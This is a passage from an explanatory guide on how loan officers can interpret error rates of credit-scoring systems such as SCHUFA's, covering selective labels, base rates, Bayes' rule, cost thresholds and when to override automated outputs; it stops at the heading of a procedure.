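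How well a past default predicts another is disputed, and lobbyists' statistics on it need careful reading. The credit bureau SCHUFA claims in a position paper on German data protection law, *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen* (2025), that people who settled a default within the past three years are ten times as likely to fail to pay again as people with no default. SCHUFA says the calculation was externally validated, but the paper doesn't give the risk for people with no default. If that risk is 1%, nine in ten people with a settled default will pay, but if it is 5%, only half will. A lender could reasonably treat these two situations very differently.

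Sometimes the problem is the rule the software was given, even though the data is right and the software follows the rule. In Roggemann and colleagues' survey, 18% of the banks that answered the question turn down applicants who have no credit bureau record, though this percentage is rough because it represents about six banks out of 33. Such a bank would reject an immigrant with a good salary and no German credit history without making any forecast about him, and a test of the score wouldn't count the rejection as an error. Whether the rule is mistaken depends on what the bank is trying to achieve and what it owes to people with no record.

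Complaints about SCHUFA's new score often also concern its rules. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations, includes cases of people who lost points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A higher AUC would not resolve his objection. If people who move frequently do default more, counting their moves makes the score more accurate, but he could still object that it is unfair.

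The outcome a test measures may only be a stand-in for what the user cares about. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but as Rebitschek and colleagues point out, the official statistics record only people who are caught. Someone who commits another crime and escapes arrest is counted as not reoffending. In credit, testers have to decide whether a disputed 40-euro phone bill counts as a default or whether only a missed mortgage payment does. An officer should ask how the outcome was defined and what period it covers, because far fewer borrowers default in the first year than over the life of a loan.

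### Whose outcomes does the figure cover?

Lenders have no repayment data on the applicants they refuse, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender refuses 200, and 40 of the 800 who get a loan default. If all 200 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the false alarm rate is zero, the miss rate is 17% and the accuracy is 96%. If all 200 would have repaid, the false alarm rate is 21%, the miss rate is 100% and the accuracy is 76%. The lender's records are the same in both cases.

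The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the lender's records alone can't show where. The lender can't avoid the problem by reporting an AUC for its borrowers only, because that figure is usually lower than the AUC for all applicants would be. The lender has already turned away the people who were easiest to recognise as bad risks. A credit bureau has somewhat more data, since someone whom one bank refuses may borrow from another, but it has no data on how people whom every lender refuses would have repaid.

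Roggemann and colleagues asked 50 German banks to guess what share of refusals were unjustified. The average guess was 6.6%, with estimates ranging from 0 to 30%. The researchers conducted the survey by telephone and designed it so that respondents would not have to look anything up.

The 6.6% figure is hard to believe under the study's own definition, which counts a refusal as unjustified if the applicant would have repaid on time. It implies that more than 93% of refused applicants would not have repaid on time, but lenders refuse people at much lower risks than that. If a bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20% and its scores are calibrated, most applicants just above that threshold would have repaid. Perhaps the respondents were thinking only of refusals that broke the bank's own rules or rested on a mistake in the file. Either way, an applicant shouldn't take 6.6% as the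 chance that his refusal was wrong.

Lenders try to fill the gap with techniques called reject inference. The simplest is to fit a model to the accepted borrowers, use it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and add those predictions to the data as if they were outcomes. This works if refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same recorded data. They may not, because an officer who approves someone with a poor score often has a reason, such as a signed employment contract, that never reaches the database. The low-scoring applicants she approves will repay better than those she refuses would have, so the model will overestimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

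An analyst can correct for this by assuming, for example, that refused applicants default twice as often as accepted ones with the same score. But then the error rate depends on the number the analyst chose. It is better to find out from a credit bureau how the refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Those are real outcomes, but they are for different loans and only cover applicants whom another lender approved.

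The most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the system would refuse and see whether they repay. This is expensive and will leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. A lender can limit the damage by using small loans or choosing applicants just below the cut-off, but it then learns little about large loans or applicants with very poor scores. Roggemann and colleagues recommend a gentler version, in which bureaus regularly analyse refused cases and help lenders extend lending to groups missing from the data. They report that SCHUFA already does this.

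An officer who gets an error rate for "all applicants" should ask how the testers obtained outcomes for the refused ones. If they estimated those outcomes by reject inference, she should ask how much the rate changes under different assumptions. A false alarm rate that moves from 8% to 9% is reasonably reliable, but one that moves from 8% to 20% depends mostly on the assumptions.

The figure may also be an average across groups with very different error rates. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, used data on 50 million American consumers and found that credit scores were 5 to 10% less accurate for lower-income and minority borrowers. They traced most of the difference to credit files, which often had too little history to predict from, and much less to how the models used the data. Replacing the model would therefore not help much, but adding informative data, such as rent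 payments, might.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that closing a 5 to 10% gap in the precision of credit scores between groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. When scores are less precise for a group, lenders have more trouble identifying its good risks and refuse more of them. The experts Roggemann and colleagues interviewed in Germany expected thin credit files to harm young adults, immigrants and older people in the same way, but this was opinion, and the study did not measure accuracy by group. An officer whose applicants include many people with short credit histories should ask for separate error rates for those people.

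### How large was the test, and how old is it?

Ten errors in a test of 100 cases suggest an error rate of 10%, but chance can strongly affect the result in such a small sample. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 5% to 18%. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases, it narrows to about 8% to 12%. To halve the width of the interval, testers need roughly four times as many cases. A system with a true error rate of 3% has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases, so a perfect result does not show that a system is error-free.

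The officer found ten errors in her first fifty files, a rate of 20%, while the manual lists an accuracy of 88%, or an error rate of 12%. The interval around her 20% runs from 10 to 34%, so it includes the manual's figure. She has a reason to keep counting but not yet to conclude that the manual is wrong.

The total number of cases in a test can make an error rate look more precise than it is, because each rate depends on only some of them. At a default rate of 2.1%, a test on 5,000 borrowers contains only 105 defaulters, so the miss rate is about as uncertain as a figure from 100 cases. If the testers then split the results by age or income, they may have only a dozen defaulters in each group. A bureau like SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, has enough cases to make sampling error negligible, but it still has the problem of selective labels, which more data of the same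 kind does not solve.

A figure can also be correct when it is published and wrong a few years later, because the people being assessed or their behaviour have changed. Statisticians call this drift. SCHUFA gives it as one reason for replacing its previous scores, which dated from 2016. Since then, consumers have taken out more very small loans and used comparison websites more. An enquiry from a third lender might once have meant that two others had refused the applicant, but now it may only mean that the applicant was looking for a better rate.

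Drift affects some measures more than others. If a recession doubles everyone's risk of default, the order of the applicants stays the same and the AUC barely moves, but applicants with a stated risk of 10% now have a real risk of 20%. A lender that monitors only the AUC would miss this. A lender can also change its threshold in an afternoon without testing anything. The AUC and the calibration then stay the same, but the old false alarm and miss rates no longer apply.

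New versions cause more confusion because old and new may be in use at the same time. *NextGen Scoring*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, counted well over 50 SCHUFA scores before the reform. SCHUFA has said that only about a quarter of the companies that used its industry scores had switched to the new one, and that it expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch. A German bank customer refused this month therefore has to ask whether the bank used the old bank score, which has a self-reported AUC of 0.81, or the new score, which has no published figure.

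The change has upset people. vzbv quotes a man whose rating rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later, and another who had over 300,000 euros in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. The federation warns that such cases do not show how common the problem is. They also don't show that either version was wrong. SCHUFA explains that it assigns each person to a statistical group of people who had similar data in the past. Two models that group people by different criteria can give the same person different risks and both be calibrated. Consumers can reasonably conclude that an accuracy figure for the old model should not be applied to the new one.

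Version changes are harder to notice in tools built on language models, which lenders may use to read payslips, summarise files or draft recommendations. The vendor often rents the underlying model from another company, which can update it while the product keeps its name. A small change to the vendor's written instructions can also alter the results, and the same file may produce different answers on different days. A useful test report therefore names the exact model, instructions and settings, and records how often the answer changed when testers reran the same file.

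The officer should also ask what such a test counted as one case. A vendor might report that its tool reads 98% of the fields in an application correctly. If each application has ten fields and the errors are independent, about 18 applications in 100 will contain at least one mistake. Her bank may not have checked the tool as thoroughly as it would check a scorecard, because the Federal Reserve's guidance on testing models excludes generative AI.

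## Working out the chance that a particular output is wrong

To work out the chance that a flag is wrong, a loan officer needs the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would default, as well as false alarm and miss rates she trusts. The false alarm rate is how often the system flags applicants who would repay, and the miss rate is how often it fails to flag applicants who would default. Neither is the chance that an applicant would repay given that the system flagged him, which is what she wants to know.

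### A loan example in counts of people

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 20 of them would default. The system's miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 defaulters and clears four. Of the 980 people who would repay, it flags 98 and clears 882.

In total, the system flags 114 applicants, of whom 16 would default. The chance that a flag is right, called its predictive value, is therefore 16 in 114, or 14%. The other 86% of flagged applicants would repay. Clearances are much more reliable, since only four of the 886 cleared applicants (under half a per cent) default.

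The system is eight times as likely to flag a defaulter as a good payer (80% against 10%), but there are 49 good payers for every defaulter, so most flags are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 89.8%, because 898 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, but approving everyone would be 98% accurate. The flags are still informative, and a lender may sensibly refuse people who would probably repay if one default costs it more than many good loans earn.

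### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works as a formula. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, all written as fractions of 1. The share of applicants who would default and get a flag is b × (1 − m), and the share who would repay but get a flag is (1 − b) × f. The chance that a flag is right is the first share divided by the sum of both:

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f] = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 14%

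The chance that a clearance is wrong is:

bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)] = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.882) = 0.45%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In a medical example from *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. As a result, only about 9% of women with a positive result have cancer.

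Odds make the arithmetic quicker. Before the officer sees any output, the odds that an applicant would default are 20 to 980. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − m)/f, which is 8 here, so they become 160 to 980, or 16 to 98. With a ratio of 8, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one applicant in nine would default.

The ratio also shows which improvement would help most. Reducing the miss rate to zero would raise the predictive value only from 14% to 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 25%.

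### The same error rates with a base rate of 30%

According to the figures Rebitschek and colleagues use, 30.6% of people in the data behind the COMPAS risk score reoffended within four years. Suppose a court applies a system with the error rates above to 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would reoffend.

| Per 1,000 people | Loan applicants (base rate 2%) | Defendants (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
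| Rightly flagged | 16 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 70 |
| Wrongly cleared | 4 | 60 |
| Rightly cleared | 882 | 630 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 86% | 23% |
| Share of clearances that are wrong | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 87.0% |

A judge can rely far more on a flag than the loan officer can, but far less on a clearance, because it is about 19 times as likely to be wrong in the judge's case. The accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so neither of them could see the difference from that figure.

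COMPAS is a much weaker predictor than a system with these error rates. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier SCHUFA example, a system with COMPAS's AUC of 0.68 and a false alarm rate of 10% would catch only about 27% of reoffenders. Nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

The base rate has to describe the people the system assesses. A lender sees defaults only among the applicants it approved (the selective labels problem), so its own default rate is probably too low for applicants as a whole. If 4% of applicants would default rather than 2%, a quarter of the flags would be right instead of a seventh.

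### From the average flag to one applicant

The 86% is an average over all 114 flagged applicants, some of whom are much riskier than others. An officer who can see a calibrated score can estimate the chance of error for each applicant. Suppose 80 of the flagged applicants have a default risk of about 5%, 24 have a risk of about 25%, and ten have a risk of about 60%. Four, six and six of them default, for the same total of 16. The flag has a 95% chance of being wrong for an applicant in the lowest band and a 40% chance for one in the highest. If the screen shows only "likely to default", the officer can't tell which band an applicant is in.

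A lender should not apply the base rate to a calibrated score again, because the score already includes it. That built-in base rate may be wrong, however, because defaulters are rare and developers sometimes train a model on a sample with extra defaulters to give it more examples. If nobody corrects the scores afterward, they will overstate the risk, and the AUC will not reveal the mistake. For example, if half the training records are defaulters and the real base rate is 2%, a stated risk of 50% means a real risk of 2%, and a stated 90% means about 16%.

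Even without a score, the officer can make a more accurate estimate than the overall figure gives if she knows the error rates for similar applicants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have short credit histories, and 2% of each group default. The system misses two defaulters and raises 49 false alarms in each group, so the overall figures are the same as before. It is right about 14 of the 63 people it flags who have long histories (22%), but only two of the 51 who have short histories (4%). An officer who used the overall figure of 14% would greatly overestimate the chance that a flag on someone with a short history is right.

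If the groups had different base rates, equal error rates would not make flags equally reliable. With the original miss and false alarm rates, a flag would be right 7% of the time in a group where 1% of people default, and 30% of the time in a group where 5% do. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, a lender would have to accept different error rates.

### Base-rate neglect

Many people leave the base rate out of this calculation or give it too little weight, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false alarm rate of 5%, then asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every case, and 18% of the participants got it right.

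People learning to build automated systems make the same mistake. In *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, Mike and Hazzan (2022) asked 98 people on introductory machine learning courses an equivalent question about an algorithm that detects lions in photographs. Although the question was multiple choice, 61% got it wrong. The most common wrong answer was 95%, which is what you get if you subtract the false alarm rate from 100% and ignore how rare the lions are.

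A related mistake is to confuse the share of cases a test detects with the chance that a positive result is right. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* calls this the inverse fallacy. An officer who makes this mistake reads that the system catches 80% of defaulters and concludes that a flagged applicant has an 80% chance of defaulting, when the chance in the loan example is 14%. People can also overestimate the risk after a negative result. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that health professionals tended to overestimate the chance of disease after both positive and negative results.

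### When the system has the wrong base rate too

A model trained on the wrong mix of cases can make a mistake similar to one made by the person using it. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when the two mistakes occur together. They recruited 46 people in the United Kingdom, mostly with little medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten nonspecific symptoms. The instructions described the cold as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common, and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the system's advice.

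Each participant worked through 60 cases with each of two systems, in random order, without knowing how the systems differed. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on data with a class imbalance, in which about 90% of patients had dengue. The unbalanced system was 95.0% accurate on its own training data. On test data with roughly equal numbers of each disease, it was only 73.2% accurate, compared with 81.9% for the balanced system. The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect outputs from each system, so both were right half the time and differed only in the kinds of error they made.

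The kind of error strongly affected how often participants followed the system. When they were wrong at first and the system was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced system, but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When they were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the unbalanced system and 58% with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced system favored one disease and stopped relying on it, even when it was right.

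However, the unbalanced system still changed their diagnoses. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold, so they had not ignored how rare it was. Advice from the balanced system reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth. Advice from the unbalanced system raised those odds by more than half, making them twice as high as with the balanced system. Over the trials, participants using the unbalanced system also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice.

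Von Felten and colleagues call this a compound bias, in which the system's error and the user's reinforce each other. That seems too strong for dengue, since participants showed little neglect of its base rate at first and seem to have learned to neglect it from the system. They did choose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers interpret as base-rate neglect, but the symptoms may have looked more like influenza. The patients also came from data in which dengue was as common as the other two diseases, so choosing it more often was not necessarily a mistake in these cases.

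The results on switching are firmer than those on compound bias because the researchers registered the switching hypotheses and test in advance, but changed their analysis of the diagnoses afterwards. They acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or answer already seen, could explain part of the pattern. If something similar happens in lending, a loan officer who works for months with a system that flags too many people may start to see likely defaulters in files even before she looks at the score.

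### Whether counts of people help

The loan example began with counts because there is good evidence that people find them easier than percentages. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They follow one group of people through the calculation, so the base rate is already in the numbers. In the example, 20 of 1,000 applicants would default, 16 of those 20 get a flag, and so do 98 of the other 980. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and found that counts improved performance. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports an improvement from about 4% correct answers with percentages to about 24% with counts.

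Researchers disagree about why counts help. One theory is that human minds evolved to learn from counting events, and another is that counts make it easier to see which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues treat counts as an aid for beginners and point out that training also improves performance with percentages. Even with counts, three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found one reason people fail problems stated in counts by asking 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their working. The students converted the counts into percentages 49% of the time. They solved only 9% of the problems they converted, compared with 61% of those they kept in counts. The strongest mathematicians in the sample were no more likely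 than the rest to use counts, so ability may not explain the gap, even though the students chose their own method.

This suggests that staff need practice in using counts, as well as a manual that contains them. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists. Before training, 21% could work out from percentages the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer. After they learnt to translate the percentages into counts, 87% could. Pictures may help too. In two experiments with prenatal test results, *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found that almost nobody got the right answer without counts. Counts and a pictorial summary greatly improved understanding, though most people still missed the right answer.

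The evidence on algorithms is weaker. Mike and Hazzan gave a second group of 153 learners the lion question in percentages and a similar question about diseased tomato plants in counts. The learners got 50% right with percentages and 58% with counts, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three groups compared. But the tomato question was a poor test of natural frequencies. It gave the false alarms as 5 out of 100 healthy plants and the disease as 1 plant in 1,000, so the learners still had to combine figures with different totals.

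Counts are harder to use when a case goes through two systems in a row. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students problems in both counts and odds. For one positive test, 36.2% were right with counts and 21.6% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, odds worked better, but few students were right with either format (4.9% with counts and 10.6% with odds).

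In the loan example, a flag from a second system with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 8 again, from 16:98 to 128:98. This would raise the chance that the applicant would default from 14% to 57%, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. If both use the same credit file, which still lists a repaid debt, the second flag may add almost no information.

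## Deciding whether to follow the output, check it or override it

The lender in the loan example may be right to refuse everyone the system flags, even though only 14% of the flags are correct. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs and whether the officer has information the system lacks.

### The cost threshold

Suppose the lender gains 6 for every 100 it lends to someone who repays, and loses 60 for every 100 it lends to someone who defaults. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. With p as the chance that the applicant will default, the average result of lending 100 is:

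6 × (1 − p) − 60 × p

This is negative when p is above 6 / (6 + 60), or 9.1%. The general rule is to refuse when the chance of default exceeds gain / (gain + loss).

Only 14% of flagged applicants default, but the lender still does better by refusing them. If it lent 100 to each of the 114, it would earn 588 from the 98 who repay and lose 960 on the 16 who default, leaving it 372 worse off than if it had refused them all. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. It can be rational to act on the less likely possibility if wrongly dismissing it would be expensive.

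The lender has to measure every gain and loss from the same starting point. It can easily count the 6 it earns from a good borrower twice, as a profit when it makes the loan and as a loss when it refuses. That doubles the gain to 12 and raises the threshold to 12/72, or 16.7%, so the lender would approve the flagged applicants and lose the 372. Elkan found a related mistake in a cost table published with a set of German credit data. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The threshold still comes out right, but the totals mislead anyone comparing two groups of applicants with different shares of good payers.

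The rule also needs calibrated scores, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. If the stated risks are double the true ones, a lender with a 9.1% threshold will refuse people whose true risk is 5% and give up an average profit of 2.7 on each.

A lender with a calibrated score can do better than refusing all 114. In the breakdown given earlier, 80 of them had a default risk of about 5%. Lending to those 80 earns 216, from 76 good loans and four defaults, and refusing the other 34 avoids a loss of 588. The system's cut-off is too low for this lender's costs, and the lender can raise it without using staff time.

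The lender could also charge flagged applicants more. If the gain on a good loan rises from 6 to 10, the threshold becomes 14.3% and the lender roughly breaks even on the flagged group. However, a more expensive loan is harder to repay, and the safest applicants in the group may borrow elsewhere.

Banks often find it hard to estimate the two costs. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) suggests a shortcut for a lender whose interest only just covers its expected losses. That lender's threshold equals the base rate, so it should refuse anyone riskier than average. With a base rate of 2% and a loss of 60, it would earn only about 1.2 on each good loan. The lender in the example earns five times as much, so it can accept risks of up to 9.1%.

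### Whose costs count

The 9.1% threshold is based only on the lender's gains and losses. An applicant who would have repaid also loses something when the lender refuses him, perhaps the car he needed to get to work. If the loan is worth 6 to him beyond what he pays for it, the combined gain is 12, the threshold rises to 16.7% and the flagged group should get its loans. The arithmetic is the same as in the double-counting mistake, but adding the gains is correct here because the lender and the applicant each gain 6.

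Defaults hurt borrowers too, through debt collection and a damaged credit record. If a default costs the borrower 20, the threshold drops to 13.0% and refusal is again slightly better. These figures are guesses, and a commercial lender will normally ignore the applicant's costs unless the law or its own policy requires otherwise. But ignoring them treats them as zero, which is surely wrong too.

When the state accuses someone, a false alarm may be a worse mistake than a miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so it rises above 50% when false alarms cost more. Suppose a benefit agency judges that stopping an honest claimant's payments is ten times as bad as paying a dishonest one. It should then stop payments only if the chance of fraud exceeds 10/11, or about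 91%. A flag that is right 14% of the time falls far short of that, and even the flags on defendants in the earlier example, which were right 77% of the time, would not be enough.

An agency that considers only its budget will set a much lower threshold, because overpayments appear in its accounts and a claimant's unpaid rent does not. The costs in the formula need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give unpaid rent relative to an overpayment, because accuracy figures don't measure that.

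The same flag may still justify a check. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets a separate threshold for each bank transfer, equal to the cost of handling an alarm divided by the amount of the transfer. If an alarm costs 10 euros to handle, the bank should look into a 1,000-euro transfer when the chance of fraud is above 1%, but a 50-euro transfer only when it is above 20%. A benefit agency could use similar reasoning to decide when to ask a claimant for a document. But if it stops payments while it waits, the claimant already suffers much of the harm of an accusation, so the agency should apply the higher threshold for an accusation.

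### Why reliance should not match accuracy

So far the officer has had only the flag to go on, but usually she also has an opinion of her own. If she knows that the system is right 90% of the time, agreeing with it about 90% of the time would make her decisions worse.

Suppose the system is right on 90 files out of 100, the officer would be right on 80 by herself, and their errors are independent. For simplicity, suppose also that both kinds of error are equally harmful.

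| Files out of 100 | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

She and the system disagree on 26 files, and the system is right on 18 of them, or 69%. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 files right. To agree with it in 90 final decisions, she has to override it on ten of the 26. If she picks those ten at random, about seven of her overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one and about three correct a wrong one, so she ends up with about 86 right.

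The officer would still be wrong in most disagreements if the errors were not independent. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right, so the more accurate one must be right in most of the disagreements, however their errors overlap. If both are wrong on six files instead of two, perhaps because both used the same misleading credit report, the system is right in 14 of 18 disagreements, or 78%.

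Her opinion is still useful for deciding which files to check. She and the system agree on 74 files, and they are right on 72 of those. The lender could let those decisions stand and send the 26 disagreements to a colleague with more time. If the colleague settled 85% of them correctly, the total number of correct decisions would rise to 94. This only works if the officer forms her view before she sees the output.

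The 69% also combines flags and clearances, for which the results differ greatly. Suppose that, with the same 1,000 loan applicants and 89.8% accurate system, the officer independently recognises 80% of good payers and 80% of defaulters. Among the flagged applicants, she would approve about 78 good payers and three defaulters, so she would be right in 96% of her disagreements with a flag. Among the cleared applicants, she would refuse about 176 good payers and three defaulters, so she would be right in only 2% of her disagreements with a clearance.

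She should therefore follow every clearance but override a flag whenever she thinks the applicant is sound. This would earn the lender about 278 more than refusing everyone flagged. The real gain would probably be smaller, because she will often also doubt the good payers whom the software flags.

### How much people rely and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues, most of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed a framework for working out how accuracy depends on both the quantity and the quality of reliance. For a system that is right 90% of the time, their formulas give these results:

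| Share of outputs followed | Accuracy with the worst choice of overrides | Accuracy if she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones | Accuracy with the best choice of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 70% |

Someone who follows 90% of the outputs without being able to tell which are right gets 82% right, compared with the officer's 86%. The officer does better because she overrides the system only where her own judgement disagrees with it. Her judgement is weaker than the system's, but using it to choose which files to override is better than choosing them at random.

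If a system is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows it less than 80% of the time will do worse than the system alone, however skilled she is. At 80% she overrides 20 outputs in 100, but only ten are wrong, so at best she corrects ten wrong outputs and spoils ten right ones, which only matches the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 40%. There is no similar upper limit, since someone who follows 95% of the outputs can still beat the system if most of her overrides are right.

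Tasche proposes a similar limit for banks, based on the share of borrowers that a rating model would misclassify as "safe" or "risky". If staff override a larger share of ratings than that, either they are overriding correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed. For a model with a Gini coefficient of 0.6, close to that of SCHUFA's old bank score, the limit is about 28% if the scores follow normal distributions. A sensible override rate would be much lower, because staff cannot identify most of the model's errors in advance.

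Schoeffer and colleagues also applied their framework to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the system was right about 67% of the time. In one version, participants followed 86% of its outputs but made the right decision only 61.5% of the time. Out of every 100 outputs, they overrode ten correct ones and four wrong ones, so they would have done better by never overriding the system.

Good results over a few cases prove little. If a system gets seven cases out of ten right and a person overrides three of its outputs at random, she has an 18% chance of getting more right than the system does. An officer who remembers three successful overrides shouldn't conclude that she is good at overriding the system.

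*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes the loss caused by relying on a system too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to recognize when the system is more likely to be right. Suppose six of the officer's 26 disagreements with the system concern applicants with seasonal income, and she is right on five of those six but only three of the other 20. Her best policy is to override the system on the six seasonal applicants and follow it on the rest, which gives 94 right decisions out of 100.

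A colleague with the same opinions who always follows the system gets 90 right, and loses four by relying on it too much. Another who overrides it on six disagreements chosen at random relies on it exactly as often as she should, but gets only about 88 right. Telling the second colleague how accurate the system is would not help her much, because she needs to learn that it is weak on seasonal income.

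### When an override helps

An override is likely to help if the officer has relevant information that the system lacks, or if she can tell that its output is unreliable for this kind of applicant. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of missing information in 1954. In his example, a statistical model that predicts whether people will go to the cinema may be very accurate on average, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken his leg should ignore the model and predict that he will stay at home.

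*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives business versions of the broken leg, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion. For a loan officer, it could be news that the applicant's employer closed last week, or a signed contract for a permanent job starting next month.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) quotes Meehl's later view that hardly any other question in social science had produced results as uniform as those favouring statistical prediction over expert judgment. People still make most high-stakes predictions, such as which emergency room patients need care first, and one explanation the paper offers is that they have access to information that algorithms lack.

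A broken leg is easy to verify, almost conclusive and missing from the model's data. An officer's feeling that an applicant is honest is also missing from the data, but she can't verify it and it may not predict repayment. A low income is easy to verify, but the score already includes it, so overriding a clearance because of it would count the income twice.

Some evidence suggests that people can use outside information well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews studies of business forecasting in which participants made good use of correct "soft" information, such as rumours and advice, and quickly recognised incorrect information. Loan officers may find this harder because they get no feedback on their refusals.

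The riskier the applicant, the stronger the new information has to be to justify approval. Approval requires odds of ten to one that the applicant will repay, which is a default risk of 9.1%. The odds for an average flagged applicant are about six to one, so evidence that is 1.6 times as common among good payers as among defaulters is enough. For an applicant with a calibrated risk of 25%, it has to be 3.3 times as common, and at 60% it has to be 15 times as common. A few months of tidy bank statements might be enough for the average flagged applicant but would hardly be enough for the one at 60%.

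Overriding a clearance takes much stronger evidence. The odds that a cleared applicant will repay are about 220 to one, so the officer would need evidence 22 times as common among defaulters as among good payers. News that the applicant's employer has closed might be strong enough, but a vague unease would not.

Some banks have the opposite rule. One of the typical restrictions on overrides that Tasche lists lets staff only worsen a rating. He is mainly concerned with loans to companies and banks, where a single mistake can ruin the lender, so caution may be reasonable. In the consumer loan example, that rule would prevent the overrides most likely to help and allow the ones most likely to do harm.

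The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, expects banks to use enough human judgement to ensure that they consider all relevant information, including information outside the model's scope (quoted in Tasche). It also requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately.

### What a review is worth

Often the officer doesn't have any outside information yet but could get some by phoning an employer or asking for bank statements. Suppose the lender reviews all 114 flagged applications. The review rescues 49 of the 98 good borrowers and wrongly clears two of the 16 defaulters. It gains:

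49 × 6 − 2 × 60 = 174

This is about 1.5 per application reviewed. If the review clears five defaulters instead of two, the lender gains 294 and loses 300, a net loss even before paying the reviewers. Two defaulters among 51 approved applicants is a default rate of 3.9%, well below the cost threshold of 9.1%, but five among 54 is 9.3%, which is above it. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each file would, on average, clear 49 good borrowers and eight defaulters, and lose the lender 186.

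These amounts are per 100 lent, but the cost of reading a file depends much less on the size of the loan. The successful review earns about 76 per file on loans of 5,000, which may cover the underwriter's time, but less than 8 on loans of 500, which probably won't.

The lender may be able to get the same benefit more cheaply. In the earlier example, 49 of the 51 flagged applicants with short credit histories would repay. If the lender knows this, it can approve all 51 without reading their files and gain the same 174. With a calibrated score, approving the 80 applicants at about 5% risk gains 216. It makes sense to use such rules first, then review the remaining applicants just above the threshold, since a document or a phone call could easily change those decisions.

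Reviewing cleared applicants is worth much less than reviewing flagged ones. Even a perfect review of the 886 cleared applicants would catch only four defaulters and save 240, or 0.27 per file. A perfect review of the flagged applicants would gain 588, or 5.2 per file.

A difference of three defaulters determines whether the review makes money, and in one batch of 114 that could easily be luck. The lender will at least find out how well the applicants it approved after review repay. Until it has enough results, it could limit its losses by offering such applicants smaller loans.

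### A procedure for one file

For a loan officer with authority to override the system, the calculations lead to the following procedure:

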